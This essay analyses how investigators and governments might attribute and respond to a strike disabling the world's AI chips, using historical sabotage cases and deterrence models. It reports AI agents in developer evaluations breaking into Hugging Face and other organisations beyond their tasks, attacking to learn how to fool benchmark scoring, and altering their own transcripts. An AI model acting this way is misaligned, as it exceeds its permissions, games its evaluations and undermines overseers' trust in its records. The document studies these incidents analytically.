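- When investigators searched the yacht in January 2023, they found traces of both explosives, apparently concentrated on the cabin table.

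Ford (2026), in *Germany: Ukrainian national charged over Nord Stream blasts*, reports an allegation that the suspect incriminated himself on the phone while in custody in Italy.

None of this is proven. The BGH was applying the standard for holding a suspect before trial, which is well below the standard for conviction. The trial of Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian officer who denies the charges, opened in Hamburg on October 14, 2026. His lawyers asked the court to end it, arguing that Ukrainian secrecy rules prevent him from defending himself, but the court refused on October 27, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026). In mid-November witnesses were retracing the yacht's route, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nordstream-Prozess* (2026) reported. In the latest testimony, from early December, a man said he had seen the yacht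 off the Polish coast a week before the explosions, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Свидетель заявил, что видел яхту "Андромеда" до подрыва "Северных потоков"* (2026). There is no verdict yet. A second suspect has applied for asylum in Croatia, and Poland has refused to hand over another man, according to DW's *Germany: Nord Stream suspect cannot claim immunity* (2026).

The defence argued before the BGH that the attack was obviously the work of another state, so anyone who carried it out was immune from prosecution. The court agreed that a state was probably behind it but rejected the immunity, which does not cover covert acts of violence that infringe another country's sovereignty, including sabotage that harms nobody. On that reasoning, engineers at an AI laboratory who wrecked German data centres on their government's orders could probably still stand trial in Germany.

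### EternalBlue and the difference between a maker and a user

The NSA discovered a serious flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network, and wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Four weeks later somebody used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked up more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. In June somebody else used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which began in Ukraine and did billions of dollars of damage worldwide. The American government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

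Working out that the NSA was able to create EternalBlue would not have told investigators who used it in the 2017 attacks. This caused little confusion at the time because the leak of the NSA's tools was public. The same evidence would have been much more confusing a year earlier. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using some of the NSA's other tools since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an attack the NSA had carried out. If so, the NSA may not have known that the group had them.

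This history is a reason to be wary of inferring the culprit from the capability. The suspects in 1949 and 1979 were easy to count partly because a plutonium factory can't be copied like software. An AI model is more like EternalBlue. Few organisations can create one, but many more can run a stolen copy, and the theft may be discovered months after the thief starts using it, or never.

EternalBlue is an imperfect comparison for a stolen frontier model because it ran on any laptop and the model would not. Microsoft had also released a fix for the Windows flaw a month before the leak, so the worms spread mainly because many owners had not installed it. A stolen model could look for new flaws once the old ones were fixed.

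### How a strike on all AI hardware compares

In each of these cases, investigators either eventually found evidence beyond capability or never learned who was responsible. The time it took to find that evidence varied greatly.

| Event | Time until a public answer | What people relied on besides ability |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, 1949 | 25 days | Radioactive dust, wind |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Under a month | Tracing the connections |
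| WannaCry, 2017 | Seven months until the American government's accusation | Code shared with older North Korean malware |
| Stuxnet | Almost two years after its discovery | Officials who talked to a reporter |
| Nord Stream, 2022 | Nearly three years until the first arrest in Italy | Boat rental, border records, photographs |
| Vela flash, 1979 | None after 47 years | Disputed sensor readings |

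A strike that disabled nearly all of the world's AI chips would be most like the 1949 test in how few could have carried it out. In 1949 the wind helped investigators trace the source, but the locations of the failed chips would not, because chips would be failing everywhere. The strike would resemble Nord Stream in how many governments had a motive. It would probably attract at least as many investigators as all the cases in the table combined, and they would have AI to help them, which nobody had in 1949 or 2022.

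An attack by an AI may differ from these earlier cases most in how few people it involves. The German police have a suspect in the Nord Stream sabotage because somebody rented a boat, somebody drove a minibus to Ukraine, and a border guard looked at a passport. David Sanger could report who was behind Stuxnet because officials talked. An AI that attacked data centres over the internet would need no skipper or divers, and perhaps only a handful of staff would know what it was doing. Investigators would lose most of the evidence that solved the human cases and would rely more on judging who was capable of the attack, which has never been enough by itself.

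Some people would still know. Somebody at the laboratory would have approved the computing time, and colleagues might notice that a large part of the company's chips had been used for something nobody would discuss. Stuxnet became public despite the penalties a state can impose for leaking secrets, and a company can't threaten its employees with those penalties.

Hamre's Pentagon overestimated the capability an intrusion required, as did anyone who thought only a navy could have bombed Nord Stream. The CIA underestimated the Soviet Union's capability. Either kind of error makes the list of suspects too short. After a strike on AI hardware, people would be prone to both at once, because they would tend to assume that only the world's best AI could have done it and that they knew who had that AI.

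### Attacks that never entered the record

These cases are not a fair sample, so the share of correct guesses among them doesn't show how accurate such guesses usually are. People remember Solar Sunrise because the guess was so wrong and Stuxnet because the weapon was so strange, but they forget the many routine intrusions in which an analyst suspected a particular government and was right.

Any such count includes only attacks that somebody noticed and then traced to the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders notice 60 attacks and solve 30 of them, and that the first guess, based on ability, was correct in 24 of those 30. The guesses would appear to be 80% accurate. If the guess was correct in only 10 of the 30 unsolved attacks, the true figure would be 34 out of 60, or 57%, but nobody could know that. The unsolved attacks may well be the harder ones, because attackers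 who make fewer mistakes are more likely to avoid being identified. An attack by a very capable AI would presumably be among them.

Nobody can say how many attacks are missing from the record. Egloff is fairly encouraging in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. He writes that attribution is tedious but that states have got better at it, and that, contrary to the usual view, much of the significant activity has been attributed. Governments also keep some of their conclusions secret, so the public record probably understates how many attacks they have attributed. But Egloff can only be describing activity that somebody has detected.

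According to Buchanan's paper, the operators of Project Sauron, a spying toolkit that stole passwords and encryption keys, went at least five years without public detection. They used different infrastructure and techniques for each target so that the discovery of one operation would not expose the rest. If someone disabled the world's AI hardware, everybody would start looking for the attacker on the first day. But the attacker could go undetected for years beforehand, while getting into the data centres, because nobody would have a reason to look.

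## Intrusions run by AI models and how their source was found

In July 2026, during OpenAI's own test runs, agents running on its models, mainly an unreleased one, broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI was looking for an attacker among those runs, and Hugging Face had to work out who was responsible from the evidence on its own systems. This is the closest anyone has come to a real test of whether an attack that disabled the world's AI hardware would reveal who carried it out.

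### Who knew what in July 2026

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had hired forensic specialists and told law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents ran on, but thought it might be either a jailbroken hosted model (one tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an unrestricted open-weight model.

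OpenAI learned of the intrusion from public reports. According to its August technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on an OpenAI talk.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
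|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems | Does not know |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | Does not know |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | Asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | Still does not know the source | Gets an alert about odd activity in a test, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced some of the stolen credentials | Asks for help revoking credentials and realises that its agents took them |
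| 21 | Praises OpenAI's cooperation | Publicly names its own models |

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the intrusion from stolen credentials. While following up the alert of July 19, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already replaced two because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face also reported that it had found the network name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model were responsible.

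OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in to discover that it was the source. On June 27 a monitoring tool had flagged activity in an earlier run of the same evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

If the agents had disabled the world's chips instead, OpenAI might have denied responsibility in good faith for the first week, and other governments would have struggled to believe afterwards that the denial had been honest. The worked example gave an AI acting without being told to the same starting probability as a deliberate attack by its developer. This intrusion suggests that an AI acting on its own deserves at least that much weight.

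### An explanation nobody had listed

If the original claim were right, Hugging Face should have suspected a leading developer because of what the intruder could do. Instead, it considered two possibilities, both involving an outsider using a model that a developer had released. It did not consider that a developer might have lost control of its own model during a test. Under Bayes' rule, leaving out an explanation amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

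The public had less evidence and did no better. Nobody seems to have publicly named OpenAI between July 16 and July 21, when the company came forward. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) named no suspect and noted that Hugging Face had not attributed the attack. One reader commenting under the disclosure asked how the attackers were doing it with open weights or altered instructions. Somebody may have guessed correctly in a private chat or an obscure thread, but no such guess reached the news coverage.

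Hugging Face may have been right not to infer more, because experts disagreed about how rare the ability was even after they knew the source. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and the capabilities state of the art. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counted at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the attack, but argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led people to expect such capabilities from frontier models. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek said that an open-weight model from 2025 could do the same in most networks if somebody built the right tools around it (quoted in Willison, *10 posts tagged “openai-hugging-face-incident”*, 2026).

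Hugging Face's own view was closer to Ptacek's. Later in July, the company published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In extracts that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company writes that a capable human could have found and exploited the same flaws, and that the agents differed from a human mainly in how many things they tried. This description is more modest than one would expect, since a victim has an interest in making its attacker sound formidable.

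OpenAI's report contains some inconclusive evidence on this point. The unreleased model carried out most of the intrusion. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one method of running commands on Hugging Face's machines, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. The agents were also sharing their methods, so the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's success is weak evidence of what that model would have found alone.

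An investigator with only the victim's evidence would have had a badly incomplete picture of the ability behind the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, or fewer than three a minute, a rate that wouldn't require a leading developer's computing resources. Its reconstruction described "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had access to OpenAI's records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 700 agents taking part in the attack.

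The stolen material was probably a better clue to the source than the skill of the attack. The only customer content the agents reached was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI models hack. Those solutions are useful to a model taking the tests but to few other intruders. It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed this, and the clue is much easier to recognize in hindsight. By September, according to Willison, the company had added a note to its security file telling AI agents that CyberGym was available on GitHub and that they did not need to hack Hugging Face to get it.

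OpenAI, which developed the models, misread their motive at first. In July it said that they had broken in to get the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers they needed and had attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI got this wrong even though it had the agents' written reasoning on its own servers, so a foreign intelligence service trying to infer motive from the damage would have very little chance of getting it right.

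### How far the case carries over

The intrusion was tiny compared with a strike on the world's AI hardware. It affected parts of one company's systems and a few accounts elsewhere, and Hugging Face stopped it without the developer's help. Every capable intelligence service would investigate a worldwide strike, and someone would surely consider whether a developer's test had escaped its control, since that has happened once already.

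Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack anyone, either. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. People planning a strike would have taken more care to keep the name of a company server out of the victim's evidence, and would have had no reason to phone the victim about stolen credentials. The public learned the source eight days after the intrusion ended, faster than in any of the historical cases from 1949 onwards, but only because the party responsible announced it.

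Hugging Face might have found the source on its own. It had the server name, and someone would presumably have asked OpenAI about it eventually. The source would then have been identified by ordinary technical evidence, of the kind that exposed earlier human hackers. But OpenAI could have blamed an intruder who had taken over its server, and Hugging Face would have needed OpenAI's own records to check that claim.

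In a brief outside review of those records, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on July 7 to 13. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some transcripts were also inaccurate in places because the agents had altered them. The reviewers' remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so they did not check when OpenAI's staff first knew. The public evidence on that point consists of OpenAI's own statements, partial confirmation from Hugging Face, and the work of advisers whom OpenAI hired.

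No intelligence service appears to have published anything about the case. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI identified itself. Outsiders can't tell whether American agencies knew the source on July 14. The intrusion is therefore fair evidence of what a technology company and the press can infer in a week, but it is almost no evidence of what the NSA can infer.

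A strike on AI hardware would make it harder to analyze the logs. Hugging Face needed AI to make sense of its logs, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. After a worldwide strike, investigators would have hardly any chips left to run such a model, and the machines that still worked might belong to the main suspect.

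### What developers' records can establish

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The break-ins involved six runs, about one in 23,500.

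Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models were capable of far more, but they had used basic techniques available to almost any hacker, such as exploiting weak passwords. Even an alert victim would have had little reason to suspect a leading developer. The source could not be inferred from the skill these attacks required, but the records identified it in a day.

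But the earliest of these intrusions dated from April. Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months and searched for it only after a competitor's embarrassment prompted it to. Developers' records are excellent evidence once somebody searches them knowing what to look for. OpenAI, too, had records of its agents' activity throughout the nine days in which it did not know what they had done.

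In an earlier case, an outsider controlled the model, and the same kind of evidence revealed the source. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign run with Claude Code and linked the campaign to a Chinese state group. Anthropic had noticed the suspicious use in its own systems, traced the accounts and closed them. Pinggy, a company that sells networking tools, says 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical steps were automated.

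The model's owner and the attacker in this campaign came from rival countries, so a victim who assumed that the attack came from the model's home country would have blamed the United States. Anthropic could see who was instructing Claude to the extent that account details and the instructions themselves revealed it. Its conclusion that the Chinese state was behind those accounts is harder for others to check, because Anthropic published little of its evidence.

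The owner of an AI used in an attack can also be the victim. In the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers hijacked an AI tool that belonged to Binance, so investigators who asked only whose AI was used would have been led back to Binance. An attacker who took over the AI systems that run a cloud company's data centres could create the same confusion on a larger scale, because the company's own software would appear to have shut down its chips.

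In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and espionage cases, the developer's records did more to identify the source than anything visible in the attack itself. All three identifications also depended on the developer being willing to check its records and disclose what it found. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to disclose what their own models had done, since victims or employees might have exposed them later, and in the espionage case Anthropic was reporting somebody else's crime. A developer that had deliberately disabled the world's AI hardware would have a strong reason to destroy its records before anyone asked for them. If the attacker had stolen the model, the developer might have no record of the attack.

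OpenAI or Anthropic would find it difficult to destroy every record of an attack, because the cloud companies they rent machines from would probably hold separate records of which machines were busy and how much data left the building. Those records could show that a developer was running something very large in the hours before the chips failed, but not what a model had been told to do. Google owns its machines, so an investigator would have to ask Google for both the developer's records and the data center's.

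## Models and surveys of blame, denial and retaliation

Investigators might still not be certain who had disabled the chips after searching every record that developers and cloud companies agreed to hand over, and governments would have to decide what to do anyway. In the worked example, the leading developer or its AI was about 73% likely to be responsible, given signs of an exceptional AI. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much a government would gain by striking the right party and lose by striking the wrong one.

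### How sure a government has to be

Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, B the benefit of striking a guilty suspect, and C the cost of striking an innocent one. A strike has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so it beats doing nothing if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If C is four times B, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%, and a government that was 73% sure should hold back. Nobody knows the real ratio, but for a military strike C is probably well above B, because C would include a war with a country that had done nothing while the real attacker stayed free.

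B could rise quickly. A government that feared a second attack would gain more from hitting the attacker, because doing so might prevent the second attack. In the table, C stays at 4 and B increases.

| B, with C fixed at 4 | Threshold | Is 73% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | No |
| 1.5 | 72.7% | Just |
| 4 | 50% | Yes |
| 6 | 40% | Yes |

Raising B by half is enough to turn restraint into retaliation, even with no new evidence about who carried out the attack. Raising it to 6 can lead a third country that follows the rule to strike two states, knowing that at least one of them is innocent. This happens in the worked example if the rival state might hold a stolen copy of the leader's model. The probability of guilt is then about 45% for the leader and about 47% for the rival, both above the 40% threshold for retaliation.

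Milder responses, such as sanctions on a company, need less certainty because they do limited harm if the company is innocent. If B and C are equal, a 50% probability is enough. Punishing people for a deliberate attack needs more certainty, because the 73% includes the possibility that an AI acted without orders. The probability that the leader attacked deliberately was only 37%, so punishment would be justified only if B were more than 1.7 times C.

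### The blame game

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a two-player "blame game". The attacker decides whether to attack, and if it does, the victim decides whether to blame it. An attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, and a victim is "knowledgeable" if it can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable.

A victim that can't tell has to rely on its own estimate, v, of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains the victim g. Blaming an invulnerable one costs it C, because it looks weak or provokes retaliation. Saying nothing costs it n, mostly in public anger. The victim should blame the attacker if

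v > (C − n) / (g + C)

If silence carries no penalty (n = 0), this threshold has the same form as the one for retaliation. But v is not a probability of guilt, so a victim can be certain who attacked it and still have a low v. With C at 4 and g at 1, the threshold is 80% when n is 0 and 60% when n is 1.

The damage from the attack does not appear in the formula because the victim suffers it whether or not it accuses anyone. Worldwide damage would affect the decision mainly by making silence harder to defend at home. If n reached C, the threshold would be zero, and the victim would blame its suspect on almost any evidence.

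In this model, being able to identify the attacker often fails to prevent an attack. An attacker that blame can't hurt should always attack, however good the victim's investigators are. A vulnerable attacker facing a confident victim should still attack if it gains more from the attack than it loses from the blame. A team that believed it was saving humanity would value success very highly, so it might attack even if it were certain to be exposed.

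Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility Syria was building, or even acknowledge that the attack had happened. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it had no good way to retaliate, and accusing Israel without punishing it would have made Syria look weak. A small country that correctly traced the loss of its chips to the American government would be in much the same position. If the American government traced the same kind of attack to a company in California, it could send the police.

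Other governments might also not distinguish between the company and its host state. After Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza in 2008, Israel warned that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for any attack from there. A government that applied the same standard to Washington would only need to show that the strike came from a company Washington could have controlled, not that an American official had ordered it.

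### Hiding behind the obvious suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) allows any number of possible attackers, whereas the blame game has only one. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a noisy signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the servers the attacker used and the style of the code, and can retaliate against one suspect, several or none.

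An attacker gains a private benefit, x, from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. This is the same threshold as C / (B + C), with B = y and C = 1 − y.

The central result of Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more often too. The defender becomes more willing to blame the aggressive attacker for any attack and less willing to blame anyone else, so the others have less to fear. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that an American policy aimed only at China and Russia would, for the same reason, tempt other adversaries to attack.

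The same reasoning makes it harder to tell who carried out a strike on AI hardware. In the worked example, the second developer ended up with an 11% probability of being responsible and the rival state with 13%. Even if one of them had done it, its probability would be far below every threshold in the table, and a frightened government might attack the leader instead. Anyone else able to disable the world's chips becomes safer as people grow more convinced that only the leader could do it.

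The defender in the model allows for this, as a sensible one would, so a quiet attacker can never count on being ignored completely, and the most aggressive attacker has to be more selective about when to attack. But the model's defender also knows how likely each suspect is to attack, and nobody knows that for a kind of attack that has never happened. The model is also of little use against an attacker whose x is greater than 1, because such an attacker will attack whatever the defender threatens. That probably describes a team that thinks it is preventing extinction, and it may also describe an AI acting without orders.

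### How better evidence can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that whether better attribution discourages attacks depends on which mistakes the defender makes less often. A defender can raise a false alarm, miss an attack, or blame the wrong attacker. Reducing false alarms always helps. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can tell who carried out the newly detected ones, but it can backfire if they are hard to attribute.

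In their example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A third of Saudi attacks also look Israeli, a third look Saudi, and Iran misses the other third. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76% sure that it is, so it retaliates.

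Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be sure that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which starts attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence in blaming Israel falls to about 62% and it stops retaliating against Israel too. Both countries now attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects every Israeli attack.

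Another example has a single suspect, North Korea. American investigators learn that only North Korean hackers use a certain snippet of code, though they can't always find it after an attack. If they find it, they are certain North Korea was responsible, but if they don't, they begin to doubt it and become less willing to retaliate on the ordinary evidence. With the paper's numbers, this raises the chance of an attack from a quarter to a third.

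Signs of exceptional AI ability in an attack could work like that snippet. If governments expected any attack by a leading developer to show such ability, a crude, partial strike would make the developer look innocent.

A government could decide in advance how it would respond. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report that a group of more than 20 experts ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the field's most important priority. Baliga and colleagues find that committing in advance reduces attacks, because a defender who decides afterwards tends to retaliate too little. But they add that it may be better to promise less retaliation after an especially ambiguous attack, and that threats should focus on the potential attackers who are easiest to identify and most likely to be deterred.

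They also find that giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, since a defender who is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use it instead of the stronger one. A defender who is 73% sure might reasonably choose sanctions over missiles, but an attacker who expected that choice would have less reason to hold back.

### Secrets that everybody knows

An attacker may not need to stay hidden. Covert action traditionally depends on plausible deniability, meaning that a government can deny its role and may be believed. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that this was often a myth. Many well-known covert operations were open secrets, and governments kept using them because they still benefited from refusing to admit them. Cormac and Aldrich call this implausible deniability.

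British officials were already distinguishing untraceable operations from deniable ones in the mid-1960s. In an untraceable operation, Britain's role "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved". A deniable operation could leave evidence of Britain's involvement, as long as ministers thought they could get away with denying it in Parliament or at the United Nations. President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about one secret British campaign of that period, against Egyptian interests in Yemen, to send the people running it a Christmas card.

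Israel's attack on the Syrian facility shows how this can suit both sides. According to Cormac and Aldrich, Israel wanted to show its resolve to Iran, so the attack worked as a warning only if nobody believed Israel's denials. Syria had its own reasons to keep quiet. De Buchet argues in *Crisis of Secrecy* (2025) that better attribution has helped NATO respond collectively to Russia, and that the Kremlin has countered with operations that others can identify but it does not acknowledge.

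Sometimes a victim helps to keep the secret. The political scientist Austin Carson studied such cases in his 2018 book *Secret Wars*, the subject of H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air war. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 aircraft. American intelligence soon found out, but American officials chose not to tell the public. Carson calls this collusion, by which he mostly means tacit cooperation, according to Lawfare.

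Carson thinks the Soviet and American governments both feared a much larger war. If Americans had known that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, they might have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union. By hiding its pilots, the Soviet Union also showed that it wanted to keep the war limited, and the United States showed the same by keeping quiet about them. Carson's theory accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions he examined.

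This finding suggests that whoever disabled the world's AI hardware might escape punishment even if every major intelligence service correctly identified them, because none of the services wanted to say so.

### Whether silence would survive worldwide damage

Everybody would notice the loss of the world's AI services within hours, whereas few Americans could see who was flying the planes over Korea. Governments could therefore hide only what they had concluded about the attacker. They can sometimes hide such conclusions even when a theft is public. When *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the theft of personal data on 21.5 million people from the United States' personnel agency, the US government had not publicly accused China, although many people thought China was responsible.

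The stakes are a bigger problem for Carson's theory. John Schuessler, a reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, points out that Carson's cases were wars that the major powers could tolerate losing. He thinks the theory would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where much more is at stake. Losing all of one's AI hardware seems closer in stakes to a war over Taiwan than to a proxy war. Replacing the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $400 billion at an assumed $20,000 each, not counting the work that nobody could do in the meantime.

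High stakes also make retaliation more dangerous. A government that was sure the United States had ordered the strike would still have to consider the harm a war with the United States would do, which might be much greater than the loss of the chips.

The losses would also be uneven, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies own little of it. If all of it failed, Chinese leaders might privately conclude that they had gained on the United States and have little desire to avenge the attack. They would feel very differently if one American company's chips still worked.

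Governments that wanted to avoid a war would need a public explanation, and it would be convenient to say that an AI acted without orders. People would find this believable after the Hugging Face intrusion. The host state could apologise and offer compensation, and its rivals could accept the explanation without privately believing it. The explanation would identify the AI's developer but protect whoever gave the order.

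Implausible deniability could therefore help a host state get through the dangerous first weeks after an attack. It would do little for a developer acting alone, because American prosecutors would have no reason to protect a company that had wrecked Amazon's and Google's data centres.

Leaders who stayed silent would also suffer politically at home. Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that democratic leaders who conceal their response to a threat risk looking weak or incompetent. The risk would be greater after an attack that every voter had noticed.

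### What voters would support

Survey experiments give some idea of how much pressure those leaders would face. Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, gave Americans scenarios of different kinds of attack on their country. People were far less likely to support retaliating with force after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack, even when they thought the damage was comparable.

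For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed fictional television reports of attacks on infrastructure to about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation in the experiment, and the researchers attributed this more to anger than to fear.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the type of attack, the damage and how certain the attribution was. They found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the damage. The covertness of the attack mattered most, and people were less willing to retaliate when they could not be sure who was responsible.

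These studies disagree about how much the consequences of an attack matter. Together, they still suggest that a cyberattack that killed nobody, with a suspect who was 73% likely to be guilty, would not by itself make most voters demand a war. But the participants were reading about imaginary attacks and had lost nothing themselves. Someone whose employer had just collapsed might answer differently, and a strike that disabled hospital systems along with the chips could kill people.

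### The innocent leader's problem

An innocent leading developer would face the same 73% suspicion as a guilty one. Denying the strike would achieve nothing, since a guilty developer would deny it too. The innocent developer could open its records, but other governments would wonder whether it had altered them. If an innocent developer could always produce clean logs and a guilty one could forge convincing logs half the time, then by Bayes' rule clean logs would reduce the suspicion from 73% to 58%. They would reduce it to 20% only if a guilty developer's chance of forging convincing logs were about one in eleven.

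A developer could prepare for this by sending a digital fingerprint of its logs to an outside organisation every day. Anybody could later check the logs against these fingerprints, which would expose changes made since but not anything the developer never logged.

The host state would find it even harder to clear itself. It would have to show that no official, agency or contractor had approved the attack, and the best evidence would be internal messages and intelligence that no government shows its rivals. Its past behaviour would also count against it. Cormac and Aldrich cite a private soldier's recollection of rumours in Iraq that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers to make Iraqis look bad. People willing to believe that about a government are unlikely to be persuaded by a company's published server logs.

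An independent investigator might persuade more people. In a Microsoft-sponsored study, Davis and colleagues proposed an international organisation to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its evidence. They would bar governments from joining, because people often see official accusations as political and the evidence behind them tends to be secret. They accept that the organisation could not solve some cases without government intelligence. A strike on the world's AI hardware would probably be one of them, and many of the private experts best able to investigate it would work for the suspects.

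Mistaken blame nearly led the United States to use force in 1998. The Pentagon blamed Iraq for the Solar Sunrise computer intrusions, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, according to Baliga and colleagues.

### Framing the obvious suspect

A rival could try to cause such a mistake. In an extension of their model, Baliga and colleagues let one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, that attacker prefers to imitate one that is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a natural suspect because it had earlier hacked Sony Pictures.

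A leading AI developer has no comparable record of attacking people, but it would be an attractive target for framing because anyone who accepts the capability inference would readily suspect it. Its main protection is that an imitator would need nearly the same ability. That protection disappears once other actors catch up, but if people know they have caught up, the ability no longer singles out the leader. A rival would therefore have the best chance of framing the leader after secretly catching up or stealing the model, while everybody else still believed the leader was the only one with that ability.

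Guilty attackers can also claim that they were framed. China's reputation for hacking gives outsiders a reason to route attacks through Chinese computers, so real Chinese attackers can blame outsiders. In the early 2000s, intruders took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks, in a series of breaches known as Titan Rain. Investigators traced the attacks to Chinese addresses, but the United States did not retaliate because attribution was difficult, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*. A guilty AI developer could similarly claim that a thief had used its model. If someone really had stolen a copy before the strike, investigators might never be able to disprove that claim.

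## What rivals would conclude about further danger

A government that did not know who disabled the chips would still have to judge what the attacker might do next. Under the retaliation formula given earlier, fear of a second attack makes it rational to retaliate on weaker evidence. A government's guess about the attacker's other abilities could therefore matter as much as its guess about the attacker's identity.

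### Machines that could melt other things

The machines in Yudkowsky's example would have to search the whole surface of the Earth and melt the GPU farms without hurting people or damaging vital infrastructure. In the 2021 LessWrong discussion, he wrote that anyone who could build them would probably not find it much harder to have them melt other things, or to credibly threaten to do so.

He made the remark in answering the commenter who expected the nearest authority to arrest the team. It also suggests that foreign governments would worry because the attacker would still have the ability used to destroy the chips, and would have just shown a willingness to use it on other people's property without asking anyone.

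Rivals would have to guess what else the attacker could do, and their guess would depend heavily on the method. Other governments would learn very little from a missile attack, because they already know who has missiles. A malicious update from one supplier would mainly worry that supplier's other customers. An AI that had hacked into nearly every large data centre could presumably also get into banks, hospitals and power grids, many of which probably have weaker defences.

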